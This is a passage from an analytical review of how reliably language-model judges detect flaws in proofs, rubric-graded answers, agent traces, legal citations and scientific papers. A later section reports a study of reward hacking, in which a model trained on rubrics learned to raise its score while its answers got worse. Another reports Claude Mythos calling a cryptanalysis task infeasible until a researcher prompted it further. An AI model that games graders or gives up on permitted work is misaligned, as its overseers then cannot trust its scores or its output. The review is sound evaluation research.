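The weaker judges in that study marked nearly every step correct. One accepted a general claim that the proof had established for only one input. Requiring a verdict on every step, instead of asking for the first error, helped the strongest models locate errors but made several weaker ones worse at it. Telling a judge to carry out a check helps only if the judge is able to do it.

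*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, with expert verdicts. GPT-5.5 judged these proofs equally well at its two highest effort settings, although the higher setting raised its score for writing undergraduate proofs from 53.3 to 64.5. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates and assume equal variance, as before.

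| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5, next highest | 73.8% | 21.6% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.5 caught almost twice as many flawed proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but on these figures it was no better at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. It had a lower threshold for calling a proof flawed. Kong and colleagues had deliberately kept proofs on which another judge gave inconsistent verdicts, so all these judges would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

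GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, and it often treated steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out as errors. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs, mostly with faulty reasoning or incomplete arguments, so it missed serious gaps while flagging harmless ones. When it did reject a flawed proof, its reasons fell short of the experts' about a quarter of the time.

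Repeated readings can help, depending on how the verdicts are combined. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of catching a flaw in a proof and a 4% chance of raising a false alarm on a sound one, and that readings are independent. A majority of eight readings would catch the flaw only about 6% of the time. Rejecting the proof on any objection would catch it 94% of the time, but would also reject 28% of sound proofs. This would explain why Pandit and colleagues gained almost nothing from taking majority votes of quick judgements.

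Readings by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so real gains are smaller than they would be if the readings were independent. Kong and colleagues trained a judge and had it accept a proof only if the proof passed all eight readings. On 94 held-out proofs, this rule raised the judge's detection rate from 77% to 85% and its false-alarm rate from 18.6% to 20.6%. Developers of systems that search for proofs have used more checks. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that requires 16 favourable judgements out of 16. Lowering the requirement to 14 raised the share of flawed proofs that got through from about 1% to 17%. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) used 64 attempts per proof to find subtle issues. Rejecting a good proof matters less for a system that can generate many others than for a reviewer who has one document to assess.

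### Naming the kind of flaw

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is the most direct test on omissions. It planted omissions, contradictions and invented facts in chains of reasoning and compared three prompts. Two of the prompts produced the same false-alarm rate, which makes the comparison between them unusually clean.

| Prompt | Omissions caught | False alarms | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
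| Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Based on a list of error types | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

The list of error types more than doubled detection without increasing false alarms. The prompt aimed at omissions caught still more, but it also flagged half of the sound chains. Detection of contradictions and invented facts hardly changed with the prompt, which fits the idea that judges notice added errors without being told to look but must search deliberately for omissions. The 79% is probably a favourable case, though, because omission detection ranged from 30% to 68% across all the models tested. Omission detection also varied when the researchers repeated the test on the same items.

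Directing a judge to the right place doesn't always work as well. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation doesn't support its claim. A prompt that sent the judge to the cited page raised detection but also raised false alarms by 1.0 to 24.7 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase in false alarms, so a stronger model may benefit more from the same instruction. Detection was 16 to 63 points lower for hard errors than for easy ones.

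### The weakness in HAWK

Long searches by AI models have also found flaws that nobody had planted and that experts had missed. One was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a way to prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researchers designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had come through two years of expert review.

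According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack if it could be found efficiently, and Mythos found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

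Persistence mattered, because one copy of the model dismissed the key idea as infeasible before a second copy made it work. Mythos gave up even earlier in a second project, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In its first runs, it concluded that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible, don't try, and need a lot of prompting. After a few more such messages, which contained no cryptography, the model found a way to speed up the best earlier attack of its type by a factor of 200 to 800.

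The AES case is good evidence that a model can have an ability that an ordinary request doesn't bring out. We can't infer much from it about how often such searches succeed, because Anthropic built the model, chose which results to present, and gives no detection rate for a set of ciphers with known flaws. The HAWK search also had a specific target, since mathematicians had already described what a useful symmetry would do.

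### Flaws that a computer can confirm

The HAWK attack is easier for others to check than the AES attack. It runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that the designers published as a challenge. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key, without trusting the model or understanding the mathematics. The AES attack would need about 2⁸⁹ operations and an impossible quantity of encrypted text, so nobody can run it. Mythos produced it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was right.

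The blog Cryptography Engineering, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), concludes that verification is now the bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Mechanical confirmation is therefore especially useful to a judge that is looking for flaws. The judge can prove that a lemma is false with a counterexample, or that a program is faulty with a failing input. It can then raise any number of suspected flaws, because the check will discard the wrong ones, though this takes some computing time.

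Clinical and strategic judgements usually can't be checked this way. For example, no program can establish that the answer about lifting weights in pregnancy needed the warning that DeLucia and colleagues' clinician wanted. Clinicians may disagree, and one patient's outcome wouldn't settle the question. Whether a business plan neglects an important risk may depend on events that happen only once, or never. Every extra suspected flaw then takes up an expert's time, and if the expert is unsure, the false alarms can't be separated from the real flaws.

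Finding an omission often takes both search and judgement. Once someone has identified the penicillin allergy, a search of the transcript and the note can confirm that the note lacks it, but deciding that the note needed it takes judgement. If the requirements are explicit, a program can do both parts. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) studies records of models' reasoning about security holes in software. Fixed checks found missing steps that a model judge overlooked amid fluent prose, and the judge also reported an invented violation. Model judges can also do well on explicit structures. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), one found nearly all the planted defects, including missing fields, in diagrams of three to ten nodes, though it objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams.

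A judge that is given the means to check something may not use them. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted faults in research claims and gave the same evidence to a fixed program and to model judges. Where both judges finished, the one with a calculator found 318 of 484 faults and the one without found 307. The judge with the calculator rarely used what it returned.

The weak point of mechanical checks is the translation from ordinary language into something a computer can test. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can guarantee that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but not that the stated theorem matches what its author meant. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that numerical tests of translated theorems found real defects that a model had missed when reading them. On one dataset, though, 4 of the 12 flagged statements were false alarms, because the checker had been wrongly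 connected to the project's data. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language. The system rarely passed a bad proof, but it reported errors in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs.

A recovered key proves that a scheme is weak, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it is strong, as HAWK's two years of review illustrate. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), about AI-assisted research in economic theory, makes the same point about judges that try and fail to break a claim. If the judge and the claim's author share a mistaken assumption, repeated attempts may all fail for that reason.

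### Effort, suspicion and confirmation

Expecting a flaw is the least useful of the three by itself. DeepSeek-V3 called all 247 correct proofs wrong in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), and some other models rejected flawed proofs but could not locate the error. Naik and colleagues tested three ordinary prompts. Under the one that demanded strict grading of each step, most models missed almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. Neither they nor Kong and colleagues told a judge truthfully that a particular proof contained an error, so the value of that knowledge remains untested.

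Suspicion did help in the AES project, where it kept the model working on a problem it would otherwise have dropped. The model could test many of its ideas by experiment as it went, and the researchers could spend a month checking the one it settled on. But a judge of clinical notes that started with the same suspicion would give a doctor a long list of possible omissions.

Extra effort helps when the judge has a specific task. Judges checked individual steps better when they reasoned for longer, and separate specialised prompts helped more than repeating the same prompt. Having a judge look again without a new task changed little. Whether a computer can confirm a flaw doesn't determine whether the judge finds it, as the false claim that ProofGrader missed shows. It does determine how much suspicion the judge's users can tolerate.

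For omissions, this makes the search explanation depend on the structural one. Giving judges a list of error types improved detection in short chains of reasoning, and having them check listed facts one by one improved it in clinical notes. Both methods give the judge a list of what to look for, so they depend on the quality of that list, as the failure of DeLucia and colleagues' model-written checklists suggests.

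## The case that the judge's instructions and surroundings are at fault

A judge can find a flaw that has no effect on the evaluation's result. The rubric may have no criterion for the flaw, the software may discard the judge's finding, or a record supplied with the output may contradict it. Some researchers think many misses arise this way, and that developers should repair the systems around judges before concluding that the models can't detect flaws. If they are right about the cause, judges' written responses should contain signs of the missed flaws, or judges should miss fewer flaws when their inputs change.

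Fox and colleagues' production judge was a simple case. Its prompt had ruled out omissions, and it caught more of them once the prompt told it to look for them.

### A gate that ignored the judge

Zhang and colleagues found a more elaborate case in their coffee-ordering assistant, which fills a cart and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. They ran simulated conversations, called rounds, with five to nine customer turns each. A judge marked each round pass or fail on each of three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalisation. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate program, the gate, decided whether the round passed overall.

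An analyst read the transcripts for defects the system had missed. In one batch, the researchers report, the gate caught 2 of the 9 defect patterns the analyst found. In another, it let all 100 rounds pass, although the analyst confirmed 23 distinct defects. Judging by how the rounds are numbered, the first batch is part of the second, so it's unclear how the gate could have caught anything in the first. The two catches may have come from a separate log of low scores.

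In a set of 220 rounds that all passed the gate, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note for 125. The researchers counted 114 notes that described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge had filed 113 of those under brand voice. The rubric had no heading for keeping track of the order, respecting limits such as the confirmation step, recovering from mistakes, or safety. Those areas accounted for 15 of the 30 defect patterns that people had confirmed.

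Better headings alone would not have changed the gate's decisions, because the gate did not use the scores. It failed a round only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, it failed 121, all because the assistant had not responded. It passed all 144 rounds in which the assistant responded and the judge wrote a note. A detection rate of zero from such a gate reflects how the developers connected the software, not the model's ability to recognise defects.

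### Suspicions that nobody checked

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defect, but that the rubric and the gate discard the observation. The claim about the rubric and the gate is well supported, but the claim about detection is less certain because they did not compare the judge's notes with the defects that people found. A program sorted the notes by keyword, so a note about the confirmation step counted as evidence of detection even if nothing had gone wrong there.

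The judge also wrote notes on 125 of the 220 rounds. When two people independently labelled 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a total of 16 different rounds. If the 220 rounds were similar, at least one of the two would have found a defect in about 44 of them. A gate that failed every round with a note would then fail at least 81 of the other 176, a false-alarm rate of at least 46%. People miss defects too, so the true rate could be lower, but connecting the notes to the gate might just replace a gate that misses defects with one that raises many false alarms.

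Brand voice was also the default heading, receiving 121 of the 125 notes, including both notes about the assistant's knowledge and tools. Most of the notes (105) concerned the confirmation step and related limits. Only 9 concerned the cart or other details the assistant had to remember, although problems with these details were one of the two most common kinds of defect. The evidence that the judge noticed more than it could report is therefore much stronger for confirmation problems than for other defects.

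### Defects within one turn and across several

The judge may also have lacked the information it needed to catch defects that span several turns. Zhang and colleagues rated it "medium" at catching made-up statistics, which are visible in a single reply. They rated it low on wrong prices, which also appear in one reply but have to be compared with the cart, and "very low" on confirmation errors, which span several turns. These ratings are the researchers' assessments of what the system caught, not measured rates.

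In one of their cases, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. To assess the response, a judge has to check whether the items added earlier contain dairy. The system logged the case in the "brand voice" category.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing headings and connecting them to the gate. They expect this to label confirmation problems correctly but to recover few of the other misses across turns. To catch those, the judge would also need the state of the cart before and after each turn. They haven't tested either change. Their evidence comes from one product and one brand, and the simulated conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, such as complicated diets. The samples are also small, so the 95% interval for 2 of 9 is 6% to 55%.

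*trajectory-judge* (2026) ran a more controlled test of what the judge receives by planting faults in records of AI agents' work. In 200 faulty runs, the fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge given only the outcome received the same text as for the sound version. It flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, even though it had no way to distinguish them from their sound versions. When the same model received the individual steps, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 sound ones.

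### Scores that don't follow from the reasons

A judge's score can also fail to reflect what its explanation says. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) examined models that marked computer-science exams under strict instructions. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the answers that received zero had comments awarding them partial credit. These scores left out merits, whereas Jin and Chen's judges often accepted programs after describing a fault.

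Conflicting instructions may explain the problem, because the judge was told to be strict but was also given a breakdown of partial credit. Removing the breakdown made the problem worse in all five model families tested. However, the breakdown may have been raising the scores, so the researchers leave the cause open.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with expert markers on 224 high-school mathematics answers. Gemini 3 Pro's marks differed from the experts' by at least two points on 64 of them. In 26 of these cases, the main problem was how severely the judge treated an error, and it often gave partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In two cases that the paper describes in detail, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. The judge had the marking scheme,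 so missing criteria can't explain these scores.

Better software around the judge can't recover a flaw that the judge never reports in any form. In *Critical or Compliant?*, the researchers asked a model five times about each of 50 reasoning chains with a planted omission. The model flagged only 42% of the omissions even once, but it caught every contradiction all five times.

### Records with missing entries

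Judges often check answers against a record they are given, and gaps in that record can make them miss flaws they would otherwise catch. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet standards, which are published as numbered documents called RFCs. A newer RFC often replaces an older one, so an answer can describe an RFC accurately and still be wrong to cite it.

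From the official index, they chose 48 replacements and wrote a faulty answer for each, citing the old document after its replacement. They also wrote three kinds of sound answer:

- One cited the new document.
- One cited the old document for a date before its replacement.
- One, a decoy, cited a different document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

The decoys and dated answers reveal judges that object to any document that is old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that were correct for their date.

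The four judges in the main test received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. No sentence in the abstracts announced the replacement. A detection counted only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced. When the judges also received a correct line from the record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup would have caught all 48, so this success reveals little about the judges.

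Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. Each cell in the table below shows how many of those 24 faults the judge caught, followed by how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged as out of date.

| What the judge received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts only | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
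| Texts and record: "in force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Texts and record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Texts and record, labelled an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| Texts and record, with a warning that it is incomplete | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

All four judges did worse when the incomplete record was added, although they had the same two texts in every condition. Whenever Gemini and GPT-5.5 missed a fault under the "in force" line, they reported no problem at all. A second random set of missing entries produced similar drops, from 22 to 4 for Gemini and from 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, though it shared half its entries with the first.

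The statement "no replacement recorded", which is true of an incomplete record, hardly helped. A warning that the record was incomplete restored nearly all the catches Gemini and GPT-5.5 had lost, but it also returned their false alarms on decoys to exactly the level seen with the texts alone. Both models seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record case by case. Claude recovered similarly, although it had lost too few catches for the change to be statistically significant. Gemma recovered only 5 of the 13 faults it had caught without the record.

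With the warning, Gemini caught 21 faults it had otherwise missed and raised 6 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on the collection. Almost all the false alarms were on decoys, which Shah and colleagues had chosen to resemble replacements. With the warning, no judge wrongly called a document out of date in more than one of the other 96 sound answers. In a collection where most documents have been updated but few have been replaced, the false alarms could easily outnumber the faults caught.

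The judges had reason to trust the record, since nothing in the original prompt indicated that it had gaps. But they also accepted the answers without mentioning that the texts suggested otherwise, which is harder to defend. To check whether the reply format was to blame, Shah and colleagues later added an option to report a conflict between the record and the evidence. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, so the original format had kept Gemini from reporting some of what it noticed. The other three judges used it on three faults at most.

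The texts may also have made faults unusually easy to catch in this test. A new RFC often repeats its predecessor's title and much of its abstract, and the judges seem to have treated the resemblance as a sign of replacement. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes. A judge would then catch fewer faults from the texts alone, so following the record would cause it to miss fewer additional faults.

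### When a record's silence supports a "no"

The judges in that experiment treated a missing entry as evidence that no replacement existed. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), this inference is valid only if the record is complete for the material it covers and that material includes everything the question asks about. Otherwise, the right answer is "unknown".

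Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If a complete index of all the papers has no such title, the answer is no. If a search engine's top 20 results have none, the answer is unknown. If a complete index of only the main track has none, the answer is still unknown, because the paper could be in another track.

Min and colleagues tested three smaller models on 2,500 pairs of artificial records. Both records in a pair listed the same facts and came with the same question, but only one covered everything the question asked about. A wrong "no" means that the model treated something's absence from an inadequate record as evidence against it, and a wrong "unknown" means that the model treated an adequate record as inadequate.

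| Model | Plain question: wrong "no" / wrong "unknown" | With the rule and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% / 21.6% | 27.9% / 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% / 11.8% | 12.4% / 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76.0% / 0.9% | 24.8% / 4.9% |

The researchers conclude that prompting mostly moves errors from one kind to the other, but some prompts do make judges better at telling the two cases apart. Stating the rule and asking for reasoning improved balanced accuracy by 13 to 24 points. Telling Qwen to check its own answer did shift the errors, cutting its wrong "no" answers from 27% to 9% but raising its wrong "unknown" answers from 13% to 42%.

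Even with that prompt, when the type of source was the only clue to whether a record was complete, the models answered correctly for 92–99% of the complete records but only 7–22% of the partial ones. Most real records are like this, because search results and extracted lists are rarely labeled as incomplete. On real conference proceedings, the same prompt produced correct answers for 94–100% of indexes that were complete but too narrow, but for only 3–67% of partial lists.

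The same conditions apply to the documents that judges work from. A full transcript contains everything the doctor and patient said, but not the patient's full medical history. If nobody mentioned allergies, the transcript doesn't support a note that says "no known allergies". The conditions also apply to rubrics, since an output that meets every criterion is free of flaws only if the criteria cover every possible flaw. When a gate flags nothing, we can't use that result to estimate how many flaws it missed.

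### Criteria for what should be absent

Most criteria describe something a good output should contain, but negative criteria describe defects that lose it points. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts gave each criterion a weight from −10 to +10. One negative criterion penalises a response for discussing an irrelevant section of US tax law.

A rubric whose penalties are too small can reward an answer for adding flawed content. Suppose a rubric has ten positive criteria worth 5 points each and one negative criterion worth −5. An answer that adds material that meets two more positive criteria but also introduces the defect still gains 5 points. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) tries to prevent this by having the judge set the weight of each negative criterion so that the penalty is at least as large as what the answer could gain by adding content. *MA-Bench* (2026),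 which grades operational plans, allows scores below zero because a floor would hide some of the mistakes that its negative criteria are meant to catch.

Negative criteria are also easy for a judge to misread, because "met" means that the defect is present. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains this at length in its prompt. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which judges often kept the same verdict after researchers reversed a criterion's meaning. In those experiments, a program given only a criterion's wording, without the output, predicted the judge's verdict well above chance, and words such as "not" were associated with negative verdicts.

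Long rubrics can create errors. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria it judges at the same time, even when the output stays the same. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding session into one request, every model they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. The effect was small and mixed on research reports, which are much shorter than the coding sessions. Separate requests avoid the problem but cost more.

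Naming a defect in advance can be worth these drawbacks, as it was for omissions in *Critical or Compliant?*. But a criterion doesn't help the judge find defects that its author didn't foresee, and it may draw the judge's attention away from them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a judge's instructions can be at fault. They trained a model to score well on medical and scientific rubrics in which 90.2% of the criteria required something to be present and only 8.6% required something to be absent. After training, the share of criteria the model met rose by 14.9 percentage points for the first kind and fell by 2.0 points for the second. Strong judges using the rubrics preferred the new answers, while those without them preferred the model's earlier answers and found the new ones less accurate, less concise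 and less relevant.

This is some of the best evidence that instructions can hide flaws, because the flaws affected the judgement once the rubric was removed. However, Mahmoud and colleagues show only a correlation between the kinds of criteria and the decline in quality. Judges without a rubric also have biases, possibly including one towards shorter answers.

Developers can add criteria as they find new defects. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, but notes that someone has to write them. *Rubricon* (2026) generates answers designed to exploit the rubric, then adds criteria for any problems in those answers that the existing criteria would not penalise. In *RubricArmor* (2026), a judge that hasn't seen the rubric decides whether a proposed failure is real and seriously harms the answer.

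All three approaches depend on someone or something finding the defect first. A rubric therefore also needs an open question where the judge can report problems that fit none of the criteria. The ordering assistant's judge could report such problems in its suspected-bug notes, but the notes were of little use until someone checked which suspicions were right.

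## Natural flaws and human reviewers

The ordering assistant's defects arose naturally, but researchers planted most of the flaws in the experiments behind the four explanations, and they tested almost only machines. If planted flaws are easier to catch than natural ones, those experiments overstate how well judges would do in real use. If people also overlook omissions more often than added errors, this difference is less specific to language models, which weakens explanations based on their architecture.

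### Mistakes that models made on their own

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) tested models and human experts on the same natural flaws. They collected 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on three tasks that these models often got wrong, and 14 faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the answers. The first task was to write and solve a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements, such as including a given phrase. The second was to say whether the evidence supported each part of a claim. The third was to answer factual questions, some of which had no answer because they contained a mistake.

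Twelve models then judged whether each answer contained an error. The table gives results for GPT-4's answers, with the detection rate before the slash and the false-alarm rate after it. The false-alarm rates are approximate and were calculated from the published precision figures.

| Reviewer | Mathematics problems | Claims and evidence | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 59.5% / 12% | 11.9% / 1% | 12.6% / 3% |
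| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9% / 3% | 38.6% / 18% | 26.4% / 15% |
| Human experts | 81.8% / 0% | 95.5% / 8% | 86.4% / 8% |

GPT-4 almost never raised a false alarm on the claims task, so a high threshold explains part of its low detection rate. Under the equal-variance assumption used earlier, GPT-4's d′ was about 1.1. With the experts' false-alarm rate, it would have caught about 38% of the errors instead of 12%, still far below the experts' 95.5%. Most of the difference between GPT-4 and the experts therefore came from separability.

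GPT-4 did best on the mathematics task, where the requirements served as a checklist. That fits the structural explanation, although the three tasks differ in many other ways. The experts' results may also overstate their accuracy. The experts assessed only 35 answers per set, and other people had supplied the correct labels, so an error that people tend to overlook would not have counted as a miss.

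*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) found similar weaknesses using planted flaws. The researchers altered good answers in 22 different ways, producing 2,400 answers with worse facts, reasoning, coherence or compliance with instructions. On average, five widely used judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Judges in 2024 thus missed many natural and planted flaws, but the tasks differ too much to show which kind was harder to detect.

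### Errors in published papers

Scientific papers are a source of natural flaws that experts have already confirmed. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) started with retraction notices and PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. They kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors in 83 papers.

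OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models in the main test, with a detection rate of 21.1%, but only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Its detection rate varied widely by type of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model on most of the benchmark, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

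Newer models do much better on the mathematical part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them with a single request. PAT, Google's tool, found 26 using the same model. It divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the resulting reviews. In one paper, Gemini with a single request treated a false claim about Banach spaces as true, while PAT built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. These results are good evidence that the search explanation applies to flaws nobody planted.

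The jump from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates the improvement since o3. The 21.1% covers every kind of error in SPOT, including errors in figures, where o3 failed completely. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more generous grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, although one of the researchers checked each of its decisions.

PAT's false alarms on these papers are not reported. The best available evidence comes from surveys of authors who used an earlier version of PAT before submitting to two conferences. The feedback was considered mostly or entirely factual by 55.8% of the 124 respondents at one conference and 64.8% of the 733 at the other. More than 90% at both found it mostly or very helpful, so many authors seem to have tolerated a fair number of mistaken objections.

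### Why false alarms are hard to count

Measuring false alarms requires sound papers, but published papers often contain errors that nobody has reported. Son and colleagues counted every unmatched finding as wrong because their case studies suggested that the models were unlikely to have found genuine new errors. That may have been reasonable for the models of early 2025, but it would count real errors found by better models as false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), one GPT-5 reviewer looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers and a second removed findings that seemed wrong. Human experts examined 316 of the remaining findings and confirmed 263 (83%).

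In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem by checking the objections. They ran 12 review systems on 30 recent preprints, using both the untouched originals and copies in which they had planted errors. They then used panels of models, computer algebra and short programs to decide whether each clear objection to an original was right. For most systems, the false-positive rate was below 10%. This rate isn't the share of sound papers wrongly flagged, since a review can contain many correct objections and one mistaken one.

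Less capable models can find fault with almost everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes asking three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported errors in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in more than 90% of the articles from six of the journals. A brief manual check found that some of the reported errors were not errors, some were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and others were plausible. Asking a yes-or-no question about errors is therefore a poor way to identify unreliable papers, even if many of the answers are technically correct.

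### Few natural omissions to test

SPOT can't show whether judges miss more omissions than added errors, because only two of its 91 errors are in the category that includes missing controls. Its largest categories are faulty equations or proofs, duplicated figures and inconsistent data. This may be because Son and colleagues included an error only if a critic had pointed to a particular section, figure, equation or table, which would have excluded any omission that no reader noticed.

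The closest substitute is a set of planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. GPT-5.5 caught 71 and the weakest system caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported.

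All seven missed errors were omissions, but Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were. This makes it hard to tell whether omissions are harder to catch. Assuming they aren't, the chance that all seven missed errors would be omissions is less than 1% if half of the 100 errors were omissions, and about one in five if 80% were. Litvak had also turned to deletions because models caught nearly all the errors in an earlier version, so the omissions may have been subtler than the alterations. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers.

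### The same judges on planted and natural flaws

Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, so scores from planted and natural benchmarks are not directly comparable. Running the same judge on both is more informative. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this with three older review systems and their own, which was built on Claude models. They planted 1,164 contradictions in AI conference papers, and their system caught more than 70% of those that contradicted a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn, it raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26.1% of cases and exactly that problem in 16.1%. The other systems also did worse on the withdrawn papers.

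This comparison suggests that planted flaws are easier to find, but other differences could contribute to the gap. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers. Authors' reasons for withdrawal were sometimes vague, which makes it harder to establish that a system's finding matches them. Planting also left traces in the text. People who read 50 of the planted contradictions judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences.

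A similar contrast appears in a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found that the system's judge-based checks withheld 70–90% of the errors planted to test them. Its overall score withheld fewer than half of the naturally occurring wrong answers, and also withheld more than a third of the correct ones. The checks were designed for particular failures, such as an unsupported claim, and could do little to catch a valid query that answered a different question from the one the user asked.

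Such differences may arise partly because model-made flaws are unusually tidy. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared real students' faulty programs with imitations by models. Annotators mistook 164 of 196 imitations for human work and rated the imitations more plausible than the students' programs, with averages of 4.27 and 3.78. The imitations usually contained one recognisable mistake, often a wrong condition, while students' errors were more diffuse. Mao and colleagues found a related gap in mathematics, where judges did worse on real students' reasoning than on synthetic solutions.

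Natural flaws aren't always harder to find, though. A planted flaw can be as subtle as its designer likes. The origin of a flaw may also matter less than the judge's instructions. On Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2.4% of the planted mathematical errors when a one-sentence prompt asked for a referee report, and 45.2% when the instructions were detailed. The same model found 55.2% of the natural errors in Jayaram and colleagues' test, which asked it to report errors. We can't conclude from the last two figures that natural errors are easier to find, because some of the planted ones were deliberately trivial and the natural ones had led to corrections or retractions.

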